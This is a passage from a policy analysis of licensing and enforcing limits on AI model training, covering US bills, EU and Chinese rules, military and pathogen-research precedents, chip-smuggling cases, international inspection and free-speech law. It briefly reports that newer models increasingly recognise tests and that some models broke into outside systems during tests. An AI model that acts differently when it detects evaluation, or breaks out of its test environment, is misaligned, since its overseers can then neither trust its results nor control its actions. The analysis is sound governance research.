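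Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. However, the July version, which Trahan has since revised, allowed the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (*FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). Such a risk had to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

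A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Unlike under a licence, the developer could carry on without permission until an official found a reason to stop it. This would restrict research much less, but the government would have to notice the danger in time.

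The July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), would require the largest developers to give an independent verification organisation access to their records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The access requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, including spending on fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training.

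The July version also made these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have stopped the Commerce Department from using export rules for the same purpose, giving developers more certainty but officials fewer options.

The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later substantial modifications. The university group's model was trained with less than one five-millionth of that amount.

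Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The Act is the closest of the three to an ordinary licence, because a developer would need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and it would give that practice a basis in statute. But a company could finish training a model before applying for the licence, and a thief or a careless employee could do harm in the meantime.

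The SAFE AI Act comes closest to governing development. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before both internal use and release. The government could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Officials could use this power to cap training compute or to stop companies from fully automating AI research.

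The bill is still a draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill's sponsors, including the Republican Celeste Maloy, describe their outline as a basis for further comment. Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow eightfold in that time.

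The politics are unsettled. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies but overridden state AI laws. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry that same month. Such a ban would govern development directly, but a specialised virus model falls far short of superintelligence.

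Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. A weak statute can do this if it replaces broad existing powers with narrow ones.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act applies to training at an earlier stage than American federal law does, but it doesn't require developers to get permission. Developers must notify the European Commission when they expect to cross the compute threshold. The Commission may therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, but it has no general power to forbid the run. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

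The EU AI Act excludes AI systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. National security remains the responsibility of member states, so a defence ministry that trains a targeting system has to follow its own country's rules. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that a company also sells to civilians.

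The European rules also exclude models developed and used solely for scientific research. The university group's model would probably qualify, and it would be far below the compute threshold anyway. The rules therefore leave out much military work and most small biological projects, although both are in the sensitive domains.

China's rules look more like a licensing system, but they apply to services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, a company needs the regulator's acceptance before launching a major chatbot.

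The Chinese system affects training because officials expect developers to have checked their data. A 2024 technical standard tells developers to sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. A company that ignored this rule during training might be unable to register the finished service. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and similar harms, so passing it is little evidence that a model can't help with weapons or cyber attacks.

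The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A military laboratory adapting DeepSeek's model for its own network would therefore be exempt. The laboratory might need permission from its commanders, but that requirement would protect China's interests rather than those of the countries it might target.

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already reviews some military AI before development begins. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The current version dates from January 2023, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 cited it.

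Weapons that fall under the review need approval twice. Before formal development, senior officials for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether the project may proceed. They consider whether commanders and operators could exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, whether the design limits the consequences of failure, and whether the plans for testing are adequate. Lawyers also carry out a preliminary review. Senior officials review the weapon again, with test results available, before the armed forces use it.

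The directive's reviews are a good model for a licence to train, because each review covers what officials can reasonably know at that stage. A later version with substantially different algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions may need a new review. A similar rule for AI could let a developer correct small faults without approval but require a new review before it turns a satellite-image model into a targeting system.

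The directive has large gaps, however. It exempts cyber capabilities and some human-supervised defensive weapons. It also doesn't require senior approval for a model that only recommends targets to a human, even if the human usually accepts the recommendation. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Because the department that wants the weapon also approves it, the review is better at catching an office that exceeds its authority than at questioning what the department as a whole wants.

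### Dangerous pathogen research

American oversight of pathogen research is closer to the university group's case. Under a federal policy published in 2024, scientists with federal funding had to check whether a planned experiment fell into one of two categories of concern. A committee at their institution reviewed their assessment and helped write a plan to reduce the risk. If the experiment might make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous, the department funding it also had to review it before it could begin.

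This arrangement puts the first decision with people who understand the experiment and saves national reviewers for the hardest cases. But it relies on scientists to recognise when their own work is dangerous. An earlier federal process, begun in 2017, sent only a handful of projects to its central review panel. That may be because few experiments were dangerous enough to need central review, or because scientists and funders read the criteria narrowly.

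The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens, but it didn't require them to. The university group might therefore have faced a full review for making a mutated virus in the laboratory, but only a voluntary one for training a model to predict which mutations to make.

The policy was also easy to overturn. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order telling officials to pause dangerous research of this kind and replace the policy within 120 days. They missed the deadline, so scientists had to plan experiments without knowing which ones the new rules would allow. A licence to train AI could create the same uncertainty for developers if it were based on an executive order.

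The federal rules on select agents, which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous, are more durable because they are based on statute. They apply to companies as well as universities. Laboratories must register, and people with access need an FBI security check. Certain experiments, such as giving a listed pathogen resistance to a drug that doctors use against it, need prior approval. Laboratories also need approval to keep the products of such experiments.

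Congress could apply the same idea to model weights, so that a developer who trained a restricted biological model without permission could not lawfully keep it. Under the current rules, a group that works only with sequences and measurements, and never handles the pathogen, doesn't have to register.

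## Detecting and punishing violations

Licensing AI training works only if someone notices when a developer ignores the rules. No American agency appears to be responsible for detecting unauthorised training specifically. Export officials look for smuggled chips, the Department of Energy protects nuclear secrets, and California's attorney general can seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. An investigation would probably follow similar steps in each of these areas.

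### From first signal to sanction

A specific tip from an insider is the best first signal of a violation, because the regulator learns which project is involved and what is wrong. For example, a biotechnology company might have a licence to train a protein model on restricted data about one family of viruses, and an engineer there might report that colleagues have quietly added data on a second family. An anomaly in a cloud provider's usage records, such as a run that lasts longer than planned, is only a sign that something has changed.

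The regulator would first ask for records: the data files the training software opened, changes to the code and bills for computing time. It should also order the company to preserve every saved version of the model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that American officials could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials have mostly used this power for one-off surveys of defence industries. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

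If the records looked incomplete, inspectors would visit, count the chips, compare them with the usage logs and interview staff separately. Experts would then examine the model. If the logs were intact, they could read which files went into it. Otherwise, they would have to test whether it performed better on the second virus family than the licensed data could explain. This test would not work for every virus. Hidden influenza data, for example, might not improve performance enough to detect, because such data made little difference in the experiments by Maiwald and colleagues.

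Scher is similarly cautious about testing general models. Surprising results can justify further investigation but can't prove a violation, partly because newer models increasingly recognise tests. Researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove which training data it used, but these are not ready for inspectors to use.

The regulator could order a halt at any of these stages. A company that pauses a long run can resume from a saved version, so an early order delays the work without destroying what has been done. American officials have shown that they can act quickly. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports the Pentagon technology chief's account of the June dispute with Anthropic. Michael said that the company refused to pull back a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, and that it was under export controls within two hours. This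 is one side's account, and it concerns a model that was already finished. A halt order could come too late for a 13-hour fine-tuning job, which could end before anyone read the engineer's message.

Penalties can include deleting the model itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. This is probably the closest American precedent for punishing unauthorised development. But a deletion order relies heavily on the company's honesty. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of a model across many chips and saved versions, and that nobody has found a way to verify that all of them are gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

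### Watching known organisations

Scher's June 2026 catalogue contains 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on AI research. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, eight to covert projects and five to monitored chips. The other three are meant to prevent the development or spread of dangerous models and methods.

Scher wrote the catalogue for an international halt to superintelligence development, under which any unexplained improvement in frontier models is a warning sign. Narrower rules leave most AI research legal, so inspectors would have to distinguish a prohibited project from a permitted one that might use the same code.

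| Mechanism | Precedent | Use under a narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Practical for a few frontier companies; too expensive for hundreds of biology groups |
| Record-keeping | Declarations and facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Useful for almost any licensed project |
| Review of research plans | University boards for research on people | Useful, mainly for preventing accidental violations |
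| Automated code review | Software that scans code for bugs | Limited where the data makes the project dangerous |
| Whistleblowers | Paid tips about securities fraud | Useful wherever several people know about the project |
| Intelligence gathering | Searches for secret weapons programmes | Suited to foreign states and violent groups |
| Search warrants | Criminal investigations; short-notice chemical inspections | Available at home; needs a treaty abroad |

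Resident auditors can notice things that never reach a formal report, such as a team that has stopped discussing its project. The draft SAFE AI Act would similarly put government evaluators inside companies. Records are much cheaper to check, but the company being investigated writes them. Scher suggests comparing them with outputs that outsiders can see, such as product releases. Scher also suggests having developers sign a running log of their code so that later alterations show up, but such a log would not reveal an experiment that nobody entered in it.

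Reviewing research plans mostly stops people from breaking the rules by accident, so it suits academic groups that don't realise their projects are dangerous. It also removes an excuse, because a developer that never registered its plan can't easily claim that it misunderstood a reviewer's decision.

In an automated code review, an AI system reads a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only possible violations to inspectors, so trade secrets can stay private. Inspectors would still need to confirm that all the code went through the review and that the developer had not tricked the reviewing system. For biological models, the reviewer would also need to see the training data, because the code used to train a model such as Evo 2 could look almost identical whether or not the data included viruses that infect humans.

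A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no prohibited work is under way. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate accounts, chief executives must similarly certify financial reports and can be punished for certifying false ones. Scher concedes that signed statements would not stop a highly competent adversary. They would still give several people a personal reason to ask questions.

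### Finding hidden projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find secret projects. The main model for paid tips is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would not work well in AI law while fines are small. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for an engineer at a leading laboratory. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risk from retaliation but doesn't reward them for reporting violations. A fixed minimum reward would be more persuasive. Fines for export violations are larger, and in 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a bill to reward tips about chip smuggling.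 Someone inside another state's secret programme risks far more than their career, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Intelligence agencies would have less physical evidence to look for than they did with nuclear weapons. Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace, and many experiments need few chips. Agencies could also follow payments, chip rentals and hiring. Public documents help too, as the Chinese military's procurement notices showed.

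Secret frontier projects are also easier to detect because few experts can work on them. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This doesn't help much in detecting small biological models, which far more people can build. Intelligence can also be badly wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, so a suspected project needs checking before anyone acts against it.

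After a credible tip, a domestic search warrant can uncover evidence, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. Police could also run sting operations in which an officer tries to rent chips for an obviously prohibited project. Scher also includes lie detectors, but treats their results only as a reason to ask more questions, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

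### False alarms

A regulator that screened all kinds of computing jobs would probably face even more false alarms than a provider checking fine-tuning jobs. Suppose it screens 100,000 jobs, 10 of them prohibited, with a test that catches 95% of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

True alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one flagged job in 100 is a real violation. If each alarm takes an investigator two days, checking all of the roughly 1,000 alarms would take about 2,000 working days, or roughly nine people for a year. These figures would barely change even if the regulator caught every prohibited job. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.01%.

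A second check is more realistic. If it keeps 90% of the real violations and rules out 95% of the false alarms, investigators are left with eight or nine violations and about 50 false alarms. One in seven of the remaining cases is then real, and investigating them all takes fewer than 120 working days.

These figures hold only if the two checks make different errors. If both look for virus data, they will flag the same vaccine laboratories. The second check should use other evidence, such as the customer's identity or the register of approved projects. Looking up a permit takes almost no effort and could clear many cases before anyone asks to see private files. The regulator should not halt a job on the first alarm alone, because doing so would stop about 100 lawful jobs for every prohibited one.

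The 95% catch rate is also optimistic for developers who try to hide their work. They could split a project into smaller jobs or disguise its data, and a test that performs well on ordinary cases might miss most such projects.

### How large a penalty must be

A simple model of deterrence compares what a violator expects to gain with what it expects to lose. A fine deters if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught and fined, F is the fine and G is the gain from the violation. If the gain is $10 million and the chance is 5%, the fine must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.05, or $200 million. If the chance rises to 50%, anything above $20 million is enough.

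| Law | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine | Conduct it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | 20 years | Criminal: $1 million per violation. Civil: $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | Exporting, or helping with certain foreign projects, without a required licence |
| Atomic Energy Act | Life for intent to harm the United States or help another nation; 10 years for reason to believe it would happen | $100,000 with intent; $50,000 with reason to believe | Giving Restricted Data to unauthorised people |
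| California's SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation | Breaches of a large developer's reporting duties or its own safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaches of similar duties |

None of these laws punishes a developer in the United States simply for training a dangerous model. The state fines are also too small to deter a large company through cost alone. A $1 million fine would not outweigh a $10 million gain even if the company were certain to be caught, although bad publicity might.

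The export figures come from BIS's *Penalties* page, which gives the civil maximum as of January 2025. The statute, as published by GovInfo, reserves criminal penalties for people who act wilfully, so a careless exporter would normally face only civil ones. At a 5% chance of detection, a fine of twice the transaction's value has an expected cost of 10% of that value, so it deters only sellers who expect to make less than that on the deal. A U.S. Senate bill would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, which would raise that threshold to 20% at the same chance of detection.

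Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay the current maximum penalty, about $252.5 million, over exports to China. Mondaq (2026) dates the settlement to 11 February 2026 and describes the penalty as the second-highest BIS has imposed. But BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, often much less, according to LexBlog. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, considers even the maximum insufficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

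In addition to fines, BIS can bar a company from taking part in exports, which might put a chip distributor out of business. Managers can also face prison, which they can't treat as a business expense the way they can a fine. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Comparing penalties with profits is little help in predicting what a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service will do, since either may expect no profit and may not fear an American court.

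### What the chip-smuggling cases show

Chip smuggling cases offer the best recent evidence of how enforcement works. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the largest case in March 2026, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming to be the final user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

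The alleged deception shows how an inspection can fail. The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working copies of the servers for an audit by the manufacturer. Before a Commerce Department visit, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the copies. An inspector who only counted boxes could have missed the fraud. Switching on a random sample and running a calculation on each machine would have exposed it.

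The timing of the charges is more worrying, because prosecutors announced them ten months after the last of those shipments. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s, they could train a model like Llama 3.1 in about 15 weeks. Punishment might deter the next smuggler, but the buyers had plenty of time to train a model before the charges were announced.

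Other cases followed a similar pattern of front companies, false paperwork and third countries:

| Case | Alleged or admitted conduct | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | Chips sent through a company posing as an estate agent | Four people charged; authorities disrupted two of four shipments |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips exported or almost exported | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty |
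| Thailand route, March 2026 | Attempt to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips | Three people charged |
| California, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers sent to China | One man arrested |

In the Florida case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the authorities acted before all the hardware had left the country. Fortune (2025) reports that the disrupted shipments included 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers with H100 chips. But *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that 400 older A100 chips had already been exported. Four hundred A100s are more than enough to fine-tune a model.

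In the Texas case, which went furthest, the U.S. Department of Justice says that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, two months before prosecutors made the case public. His sentence does not appear to be public. The Thailand case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*) and the California case (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*) still rest on allegations.

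Dennis counts eleven people charged since November 2025 over roughly $974 million of hardware. That figure combines completed exports, attempted exports and payments, and excludes the Thailand case. More importantly, nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected, so we can't infer from these cases whether the chance of being caught is 5% or 50%. The cases show that investigators can uncover elaborate schemes, but usually after many of the chips have gone.

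### Builders and models beyond reach

One of the three men charged in the server case, Ruei-Tsang Chang of Taiwan, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. A builder who stays in a country that won't hand over suspects has little reason to fear an American prison sentence. But the United States can cut that builder's organisation off from American chips and punish suppliers and brokers who travel or have assets elsewhere. These measures work best while the builder still needs something from abroad, and a group that already has a few chips and an open-weight model may not.

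A conviction also doesn't undo the development. Barnett thinks the authorities might stop a model from spreading further if it has reached only a few people, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had kept another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, punishing the person who published them mainly warns others. Investigators would do better to focus on the period before publication.

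Governments create another gap when they exempt their own military models, as the European and Chinese rules largely do. In the United States, a state attorney general can't fine the Pentagon for training a model on records it shouldn't have used. Enforcement inside a government therefore depends on internal inspectors, legislators with access to classified information, and staff willing to report their superiors.

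Leaders can help detect violations by ordering staff to report them. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. The agency compiled their reports in a file that became known as the "Family Jewels", and press reports about the abuses helped prompt congressional investigations in 1975. Scher cites the order as a model for leaders who want to discourage secret AI projects. Such an order would not help if the leaders themselves wanted the project.

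### International inspection

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check that each country properly regulates its own frontier developers. It would begin with shared model tests and common safeguards, and only later try data-centre audits and inspections. Under a separate agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules, which would give countries that need foreign chips a strong reason to admit inspectors.

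International AI inspections would be hard to enforce in the United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers and the most power to refuse. The nuclear system has the same problem. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites in most countries, but the five officially recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer. An AI agency built the same way might monitor every country except the United States and China.

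States have understandable reasons to refuse inspections. Inspectors might be spies, and a data centre that trains AI models may also hold military plans or a company's most valuable code. A government might also suspect that a rival is hiding a second site, in which case opening its own sites to inspectors would only reveal its secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets. The convention still has no inspection system.

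Nuclear arms control offers a more hopeful precedent. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Earlier and later treaties also let each side watch the other with satellites and forbade interference with this monitoring. Governments could use satellite images, power-supply data and chip-purchase records to look for large undeclared data centres without entering them. Small clusters would be harder to detect than missiles and launchers, which are big and easy to count, because eight chips fit in an office.

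The Chemical Weapons Convention formally goes further. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. A government that accuses another and finds nothing damages its diplomatic relations, and its request may reveal what its spies know. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for secret AI projects. That would make an inspection look less like an accusation by a rival, although a host could still delay the visit long enough to move a few chips.

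Inspections also need to be backed by penalties. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that people ignore rules that aren't enforced, and that enforcement without verification encourages secret evasion. No court can make a major power comply by fining it, so other states would have to rely on trade sanctions, refusing to sell it chips or, in Barnett's most extreme case, military force. Such threats might be credible against a huge training run that could endanger everyone, but few governments would make them over a small biological model trained on a handful of chips, which inspectors would probably never find.

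## The cost to research and the legal limits

Permits, audits and inspections mostly burden researchers who would never have done anything dangerous. In the United States, courts might also strike down some of these controls, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and a model or its code may count as speech.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks speech before publication, whereas most speech laws punish it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To win such a case, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government persuaded a trial judge of something similar in the *Progressive* case.

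Mark and Scher apply two lines of precedent to AI. Classifying AI research and banning its publication would be a "classic" prior restraint, which must meet that very demanding test. Requiring a permit to release a model would be an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts accept if the scheme protects applicants well enough. They expect a carefully drafted permit scheme to survive a court challenge, but see no clear precedent for classifying research because of speculative dangers. They wrote in September 2025, before several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. The government could now offer a court better evidence about cyber models, though not about biological ones.

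### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a licence, and posting the code online could count as an export. LexPlug's case summary of *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* describes how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, set out an encryption method in a scientific paper, in source code and in plain English. He sued over the licence requirement.

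A trial judge ruled for Bernstein in August 1997, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The appeals court objected that licensing officials had unlimited discretion and no duty to decide promptly, and that their decisions were not subject to adequate judicial review. It treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but did not extend this protection to object code, the version a machine runs.

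*The Open-Weight Paradox* refers to longstanding protections for code as speech, but *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) is a weaker precedent for them than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

Peter Junger's case set a firmer precedent. Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University and worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. Officials told him he could freely export a printed chapter containing encryption code but might need a licence to export it electronically. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added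 that judges should consider what the code does, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

Code can be speech and still be subject to regulation. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but the court let the charges stand.

### Code, weights, training and outputs

Lawyers disagree most about whether the First Amendment protects weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which they compare to object code. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, sees algorithms mainly as instructions, which governments may regulate fairly freely, but a language model's weights as a record of speech that its developer has selected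 and arranged. On his view, a law restricting those weights must survive strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly drawn to do so.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, takes a third position. It argues that weights hardly ever express anyone's ideas, because no human writes or can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the marks on a CD either, yet the law protects the music. The comparison is incomplete, since a CD plays back what an artist recorded, while a model can produce endless statements that nobody intended. Paradis accepts that models differ in this way but finds nothing in existing law that makes the difference matter.

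| Part of the system | Mark and Scher | Paradis | Lawfare article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Probably protected | Usually weaker protection | Some code is protected |
| Weights | Probably not protected | Fully protected for language models | Almost never human expression |
| Outputs | Protected as the user's speech | Left open | Generally not human expression, though listeners have rights |

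The argument for protecting weights as speech is weaker for many biological models. Paradis limits his claim to language models and assumes that a protein model gets only the protection given to scientific data. The training data of a DNA model contains no human speech to preserve.

No court appears to have decided whether training is itself speech. Developers who need a licence to train can still publish their code and discuss their methods, and the restricted computation communicates nothing. The Lawfare article compares safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. Paradis, however, considers the choice of training data an editorial judgement. The Supreme Court also struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983, so governments can't freely burden the materials that speakers use. But that tax singled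 out the press, whereas a compute threshold applies regardless of what a developer wants to say.

AI outputs look most like speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that they are speech and not conduct. The free-speech group FIRE takes a similar view in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. FIRE warns that if outputs were not protected as speech, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that the court let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that stage to hold that the words were protected speech. The parties have since agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*,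 so the case is unlikely to decide whether AI output is protected.

A licensing office could face the same problem before a model exists. If it refused a licence because of what the finished model might produce, a court could treat the refusal as control of the outputs. The office would be on safer legal ground if it tested the model for specific dangerous capabilities and ignored the opinions expressed in its outputs.

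A pending case, *xAI v. Bonta*, may affect how much information an office can demand. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The Knight Institute (2026), a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the state in July. Even if xAI wins, a requirement to apply confidentially to a regulator might survive, because it reveals much less than publication.

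### What a lawful permit scheme would need

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. This is sensible because the protections are useful to applicants either way and could save the scheme if a court later decides that weights are speech.

Mark and Scher identify four procedural safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last three come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that approved films. The example of the university group that wanted to fine-tune a protein model on respiratory-virus data shows how these safeguards might work, though the deadlines in it are illustrative.

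| Protection | What the law would provide |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | A list of the virus families and measurements that need approval |
| Prompt decision | An answer within 30 days of a complete application |
| Burden on the government | Evidence of what the model would add to public models, and why conditions would not be enough |
| Prompt judicial review | A judge's ruling within another 30 days, with any classified evidence examined in private |

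The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would not yet meet the first requirement, because nobody has turned their broad descriptions into objective rules.

Under *Freedman*, the film board had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. A licensing office bound by the same rule could not leave an application unanswered or leave it with an internal panel indefinitely. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses in Dallas, however, the lead opinion required a deadline and prompt judicial review but did not make the city start the lawsuit.

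If a court finds that a rule is neutral about content, these procedural protections may not be necessary, and the rule faces a less strict test. A compute threshold is neutral. A rule triggered by pathogen data, the trigger best suited to biology, depends on subject matter, so it could face the stricter test if training counts as speech. The government might still win under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that AI help with biological weapons fits this precedent better than more abstract fears about losing control of AI.

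An earlier version of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that a licensing agency would need new authority from Congress, because courts are reluctant to read sweeping economic powers into old statutes. The later version adds that the law must say when a developer gains a legal interest in a model. A developer halted halfway through an approved training run would have a better claim to a hearing than one that had only applied for approval.

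The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic had few of these protections. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a secret letter sent without warning. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet it covered foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. If a court treated access to a model as protected speech, nearly all the objections in *Bernstein* would apply to this letter.

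### The fundamental research policy

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which says that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify the work if national security requires control. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development and research that companies keep to themselves.

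The Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology and software that result from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The regulations also exempt published material.

Much sensitive AI work falls outside the research exemption. A frontier laboratory that keeps its methods secret doesn't qualify, and neither does a university group whose sponsor can veto publication. The exemption covers only a project's results, so a group may still need a licence to share controlled data or software with a foreign colleague. It also doesn't exempt research from other laws, such as the Atomic Energy Act or any future law requiring a licence to train models.

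A group could even lose its exemption because of a training licence. If the university group agreed to keep its weights in a trusted research environment, it would be accepting a restriction on publication for security reasons. If its results also counted as controlled technology, it might then need an export licence to show them to a foreign doctoral student. Congress could avoid this by stating that complying with a training licence does not remove the exemption.

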